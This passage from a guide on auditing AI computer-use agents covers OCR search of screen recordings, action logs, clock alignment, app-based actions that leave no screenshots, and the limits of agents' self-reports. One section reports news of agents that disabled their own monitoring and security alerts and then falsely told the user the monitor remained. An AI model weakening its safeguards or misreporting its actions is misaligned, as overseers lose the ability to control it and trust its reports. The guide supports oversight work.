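| Keyword search of OCR text (BM25) | 35.3% | 58.6% | 56.7% |
| Best method using OCR text | 53.2% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| Best method using embeddings of the screenshots | 61.9% | 84.0% | 85.0% |

Keyword search did badly on Ko and colleagues' benchmark, but the benchmark didn't measure how well it finds an exact invoice number. A model wrote the questions from descriptions of the tasks, without access to the screens, so its wording often wouldn't match the text in the frames. A reviewer who types the exact number should get better results. The benchmark includes questions about which value someone entered, but the paper doesn't report a separate score for them.

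Stricter scoring may partly explain the agent's lower scores. For the human workers, any screenshot from the right task counted as a hit. For the agent, the researchers also scored results by whether the screenshot showed the evidence, so the columns may not be directly comparable.

The best method using OCR text combined BM25 keyword search with embeddings and scored 53.2% on the agent's history, compared with 51.3% for the same embeddings alone. That suggests a reviewer should keep both kinds of search available.

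Questions that required evidence from several tasks were harder. BM25 found 27.3% of the relevant tasks in the agent's history, and the best reported result for any method was 40.9%. Some of these questions were about how often something had happened, and a reviewer who counted only the events in the top ten results would usually undercount.

In tests on recordings of agents doing web tasks, VeriCUA gathered enough evidence to decide 33% of cases from screenshots alone, and 75% when it also had accessibility text. The extra text helped it support more of its verdicts, but overall accuracy was 80% either way because VeriCUA fell back on a quick first judgment when the evidence was insufficient.

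AI judges that search a recording themselves also make mistakes. On the harder part of AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 with search tools rejected 90.0% of the recordings that didn't match the instruction, but accepted only 71.8% of those that did. A company using such a judge to select recordings for human review could expect many false alarms on cases this difficult.

Keyword search is less suitable for questions about an agent's behaviour. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a keyword search of text transcripts for cases where a model had refused a task. The search missed some clear refusals that contained none of the chosen words, and couldn't give a reliable count. A wrong amount is easier to find because it is written in digits, and a program can list every number.

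Two other studies tested ways of browsing an agent's work, but neither measured text search over screen recordings. The eight-person study of *AgentGUI* compared two interfaces. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people looked for runs with features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. *SCOUT* (2026), an AI checker, retrieves old screenshots to recover evidence that is no longer visible, such as a form the agent has already submitted.

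Commercial products offer some of the features this search needs. BrowserOS lets a reviewer jump to any action in an agent's browser recording, and Upstash marks the points where the agent switched tabs. For recordings of human users, Delinea's *Session Recording* combines OCR with a keystroke log and a list of running programs. An older version of One Identity's session recorder also uses OCR, but it skips text that was on screen for less than a second, so its index could miss a brief confirmation.

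Text search can also fail because there is no on-screen text to search. Hu and colleagues observe that the most capable agents tend to use the command line when they have access to it, and produce few or no screenshots.

None of these tests measured how often a reviewer finds a wrong amount or recipient by searching an agent's recording for text. The ratings below are therefore inferences from how well capture, OCR and search work separately.

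| Question | What to search for | How well text search serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open invoice 7731? | The invoice number | Well, if the text was readable and stayed on screen long enough |
| How much did the agent pay Mill Parts? | The supplier, in the payment application | Well, if the reviewer reads the amount in the frame |
| Did the agent pay Mill Parts 1,250.00? | The supplier, then the amount | Badly, if the reviewer searches only for the amount |
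| Are any of the 30 payments wrong? | Every amount near a payment label | Fairly well, with a list of correct amounts |
| Did the agent pay anyone twice? | Supplier and amount together | Fairly well, if grouping keeps the payments apart |
| Where did a wrong value come from? | The earliest frame that contains it | Fairly well for copied values, badly for calculated ones |
| Did the message go to the right Ana Ruiz? | Her name, then her address | Badly, if the screen showed only the name |
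| Did anyone else receive it? | Every address field and channel name | Badly, if the program shortened the list |
| How often did the agent do something? | Words that appear every time | Badly, if the tool limits the results |
| Did the agent refuse part of the task? | Phrases it might have used | Badly, because the wording varies |

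## Checking a search result against the agent's action log

A frame with 12,500.00 on a payment form shows only that the number was on the screen. The reviewer needs the action log to find out how the number got there, and the records of the system that took the payment to find out whether the bank received it.

### Visible, read, entered and committed

The screen may have shown a value, the agent may have read it or entered it, and the application may have committed it, but each of these needs separate evidence.

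| Fact | Record that supports it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A frame | Whether the agent received that picture |
| Read | The screenshots, page text and tool results that the harness sent to the model | Whether the model used the value or misread it |
| Entered | The action log, with the field's contents after the action | Whether the agent changed the value before submitting it |
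| Committed | The receiving system's own record, such as the bank's list of payments | Whether the bank later reversed the payment |

A value can appear in a recording without the agent having read it, because a separate recorder doesn't save the same images that the harness sends to the model. Suppose a warning stays on screen for three seconds. A recorder that saves a frame every two seconds always captures it, but an agent that gets a screenshot every six seconds has a 50% chance of receiving it. The harness may also shrink its screenshots, so a digit that is clear in the recording may have been illegible to the agent.

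To show that the agent had the value, the reviewer needs the exact input the harness sent for that step. Some harnesses drop older screenshots from the input to save space, so an amount the agent received at step 300 may not have been in its input at step 344.

Conversely, the model can receive a value that was never on screen, because some harnesses send it the accessibility text or the page structure (the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page).

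To check an entered value, the reviewer should compare the typed text in the log with what the field contained afterwards. Accessibility text usually includes the field's current contents, but a saved copy of the page's HTML often doesn't, because it can keep the original value after someone types a new one.

### Joining the records for one payment

The table below joins the records of the mistaken Mill Parts payment from the constructed example, assuming that the recording began at 10:00:00.

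| Time | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10:33:00 | Frame 991 | Invoice from Mill Parts for 1,250.00 |
| 10:33:47 | Log, step 341 | Select "Mill Parts" in the "Pay to" field |
| 10:34:05 | Log, step 344 | Type "1250" in the "Amount" field |
| 10:34:06 | Frame 1024 | Payment form with the amount 12,500.00 |
| 10:34:49 | Log, step 351 | Click "Pay" |
| 10:34:50 | Frame 1046 | Confirmation of 12,500.00, reference PX-20418 |
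| No time given | Bank's record | 12,500.00 to Mill Parts, reference PX-20418 |

At step 344, the agent typed the correct payment amount, 1250, in front of the "0.00" already in the field, so the field read 12500.00. A search of the log for 1250 finds this step and makes the payment look correct, while a search for 12500 finds nothing. The reviewer can see the mistake only by comparing step 344 with the frame that follows it.

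To build such a table, a program needs a step number and a time for every action. It then assigns each frame to the last action before it, so a frame taken at time t belongs to step k if

t(k) ≤ t < t(k + 1).

If the harness saves its own screenshots, it can store the step number with each one, so the program doesn't have to match times.

The reference number is better than the time for matching the confirmation to the bank's record, because it appears in both, while the bank's record may give only a date. Online purchases can also have identifiers like this. In OpenAI's sample code for plugin developers, a checkout session has its own ID and a merchant ID, and ChatGPT adds the ID of the conversation. A company that saves all three with the order can trace a purchase to the conversation that led to it.

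### When the clocks disagree

The recorder and the harness may run on different computers whose clocks may differ. Actions in the Mill Parts payment come about six seconds apart, so an uncorrected difference of seven seconds would attach most frames to the wrong action. The error is hardest to notice when an agent makes identical payments, because a frame from the wrong payment shows the amount the reviewer expects.

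The reviewer can estimate the difference between the recorder's clock and the log's clock from clicks that visibly change the page. Suppose the log has a click at 10:12:00, and the page changes between frames stamped 10:12:06 and 10:12:08. If the page responded at once, the recorder's clock is six to eight seconds ahead. A second click at 10:20:31, with a change between frames stamped 10:20:38 and 10:20:40, gives a range of seven to nine seconds. The difference must fit both ranges, so it is between seven and eight seconds. If pages can take up to a second to respond, the range widens to six to eight.

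One estimate of the clock difference may not hold for a long run. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts per million gains about four seconds a day unless the computer corrects it over the network, so the reviewer should check the difference at the beginning and end of the run. Storing all times in UTC avoids one-hour errors when daylight saving time starts or ends.

### Screenshots taken too early

A screenshot that the harness labels "after step 351" may still show the page as it was before that step. If the agent clicks "Pay" and the harness takes the screenshot half a second later, but the bank takes two seconds to respond, the screenshot shows the filled-in form. A reviewer could conclude that the click failed. The agent could make the same mistake and click again, which might pay the supplier twice.

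OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a guide to the remote browser that ChatGPT can operate, warns that the final screenshot is occasionally blank even when the task succeeded. It advises users to check the source or result before they try again.

A click may therefore have had an effect even if the picture looks the same before and after it. The reviewer should check the next few frames, then the bank's record. The harness can save a second picture once the page has stopped changing and log when the page responded.

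### Values missing from the log

A log of typed text can omit a value even if the agent entered it. For the agent that typed 2,830 and corrected it to 2,380, the log might contain "2830", three presses of the backspace key, and "380". Searching that log for 2380 would find nothing, because the number appears only after a program replays the keystrokes in order.

Pasted text is harder to check because the log may contain only Ctrl+V. The reviewer can find the last copy command before the paste and open the frame just before it to see what the agent had selected. But another program may have changed the clipboard between the copy and the paste. A harness can remove this uncertainty by saving the pasted text or the field's contents after each paste.

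If a script contains the instruction to fill the amount field with "1250.00", a search of the log finds the amount. But if the script reads amounts from a spreadsheet, the log may contain only a variable name such as `row.total`. The reviewer then needs the script's output or the spreadsheet as it was when the script ran, because someone may have edited it since.

When the agent picks an item from a list, the log may contain only the position of the click. Suppose the harness shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screen to 1280 × 720 before sending it to the model, and the model replies with a click at 640, 400. Multiplying both numbers by 1.5 gives 960, 600 on the full-size frame. If the index stores coordinates for its text, the program can look up the text at that position. This can show which of two people named Ana Ruiz the agent chose, if the program uses a frame from just before the click, while the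 list was still open.

### Actions that never appear on a screen

Some agents can send a message or buy something without opening a page. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that work in the background, can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases. A Dot's abilities depend on which accounts and services its user has connected.

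A Dot can carry out such actions with its own cloud computer and browser, or through plugins that connect it to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* tell users to connect the apps a Dot needs and define what it can do on its own.

If a Dot orders something in its browser, the order page is on the cloud computer. A recorder on the user's PC captures only what ChatGPT displays on that PC. Users can watch the work in Activity View, but the recorder can capture that view only while it is open.

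If the Dot sends an e-mail through a connected app, there may be no page on the screen of either computer. The agent's software sends the mail service a request with the recipient, subject and message, and the service returns a result. To find the recipient, the reviewer has to search the log of requests or open the sent message in the mail account.

OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's cloud browser says that ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser if the app can do the job directly, and it advises users to prefer apps in such cases. If Dots work the same way, many of their emails will never appear in a screen recording, however often the recorder takes a picture.

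The reviewer can't infer the route from the browser's capabilities, because they change. At launch, the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of help articles, now describes it as working on sites where the user signs in, and lists a ChatGPT Wallet for reviewing and approving purchases.

#### Approval requests

The user's screen may still show a request for approval. In a demonstration that Keverenge describes, a Dot suggested two food deliveries, showed the details of the one its user chose, and waited for approval before ordering. A recorder on the user's PC could capture the price in that request, and a search would find it.

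That price is only a proposed value. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes a similar approval card in Grok Bot, which shows the proposed operation and its inputs. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* warns that when users make financial transactions through plugins, neither an approval nor a message from ChatGPT proves that the provider completed the transaction. Users have to check the provider's result or receipt.

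There is often no request to find. Most of a Grok Bot's actions run without a card. In ChatGPT, eligible apps can be set to allow all actions, and supported actions may then run without another confirmation. Users can also set up tasks that start when a new e-mail or Slack message arrives, perhaps while nobody is at the computer.

#### The seller's and payment provider's records

OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in 2025 to let people buy products inside ChatGPT. When the buyer clicked "Buy", ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant, which could accept or decline it, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. A log entry for a $40 request therefore shows that ChatGPT sent the order, but the reviewer needs the merchant's response to know whether the buyer paid.

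The payment service may have a more convenient record. According to Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, a completed purchase appears in the buyer's Link account with the merchant's name and a note that it came "via" ChatGPT. The note distinguishes the agent's purchases from those the account holder made directly.

### What current products keep

Products differ in what they show by default, and some of the most useful records require a particular plan or setting:

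- When ChatGPT uses tools that a website provides, for example to update a shopping cart, the conversation lists this activity in order. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that a separate list of sources groups it by website and names the tools.
- Eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can review app and conversation events through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, if it is available and an administrator has configured it. OpenAI notes that coverage depends on the app, the product and the workspace's settings.
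- The cloud browser guide tells users to review "any screenshots ChatGPT provides", which doesn't guarantee one for each step.
- OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an earlier agent with its own computer. Users could switch between its reasoning and actions and a view of its desktop, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, but the desktop view showed simplified versions of the windows. Those can't replace screenshots when a reviewer has to check a digit.

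A company can test whether its own records will still hold the typed text, the full request and the response for a payment three months after it was made. It can have its agent send an e-mail and make a small payment to an account the company controls, each with an invented reference. It should then search every record for both references, and repeat the search the day before the records are due to expire.

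The company also has to decide what to leave out of the log. Redacting an account number in the frames achieves little if the typed text in the log still contains it.

### Why the agent's own summary isn't enough

An agent usually finishes by reporting what it did. In the Mill Parts example, it could report in good faith that it paid 1,250.00, because that is what it typed. If the report appears on screen, OCR adds it to the index, and a search for the expected amount then returns the agent's mistaken report.

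An agent's report sometimes contradicts its actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that had to migrate a program. The agent removed the program's connection to a monitoring system to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October. In a separate case three days earlier, an agent had turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It took an instruction not to send messages during a Slack search as a reason to suppress the alerts.

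Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. A reviewer can't count the false statement as evidence, whether it was a mistake or a deliberate lie.

Comparing the program's code before and after the migration would check that denial more directly than a text search. A search for the monitor's name would find it in frames from before the removal, and perhaps in the agent's own false statement.

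These cases are also a reason to keep the log, like the frames, in storage that the agent can't change. Consecutive step numbers help too, because a jump from step 344 to step 346 shows that an entry is missing. But the storage matters more, because step numbers don't show whether someone has rewritten an entry.

### Searching the log or the OCR text

Searching the log is much faster than running OCR on the recording. At one action every six seconds, the 90-minute run in the constructed example has about 900 actions. If each entry is 300 bytes, the log is 270 kB, and a program can search all of it almost instantly. OCR on the recorder's 2,700 frames would take between 4.5 and 22.5 minutes, based on the estimates in screenpipe's documentation.

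| | Action log | OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| Work before searching | Little or none | OCR on every frame |
| Exactness | Exact, but as the agent typed it | As the screen showed it, with some misreadings |
| Typed text | Found, unless edits split it up | Found if it stayed on screen long enough |
| Pasted or selected values | Often missing | Found if visible |
| Changes the page made | Missing unless the harness saved the result | Found if visible |
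| Messages sent through an app | Found if the log includes the request | Usually missing |
| Unexpected notifications | Missing unless the harness sent them to the model | Found if the recorder captured them |

The log's text has no OCR errors, so an exact search for a long account number is more reliable in the log than in the frames. But the log keeps numbers in whatever format the agent entered them, so a separate field for amounts is as useful there as in the frame index.

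The two searches fail for different reasons, so a mismatch between their results is useful. If the log contains an amount that the OCR text lacks, the OCR may have misread it, the form may have altered it, or the agent may have sent it through an app. If the OCR text contains an amount that the log lacks, the agent may have pasted it, or it may only have appeared on the page.

To find out how much the company paid, it is often quickest to start with the bank's list of payments, which doesn't require searching the recording or the log. The log and the frames then help explain the figure. If the bank lists 12,500.00 and the log has "1250" at step 344, the reviewer can go straight to the frames just before and after that step.
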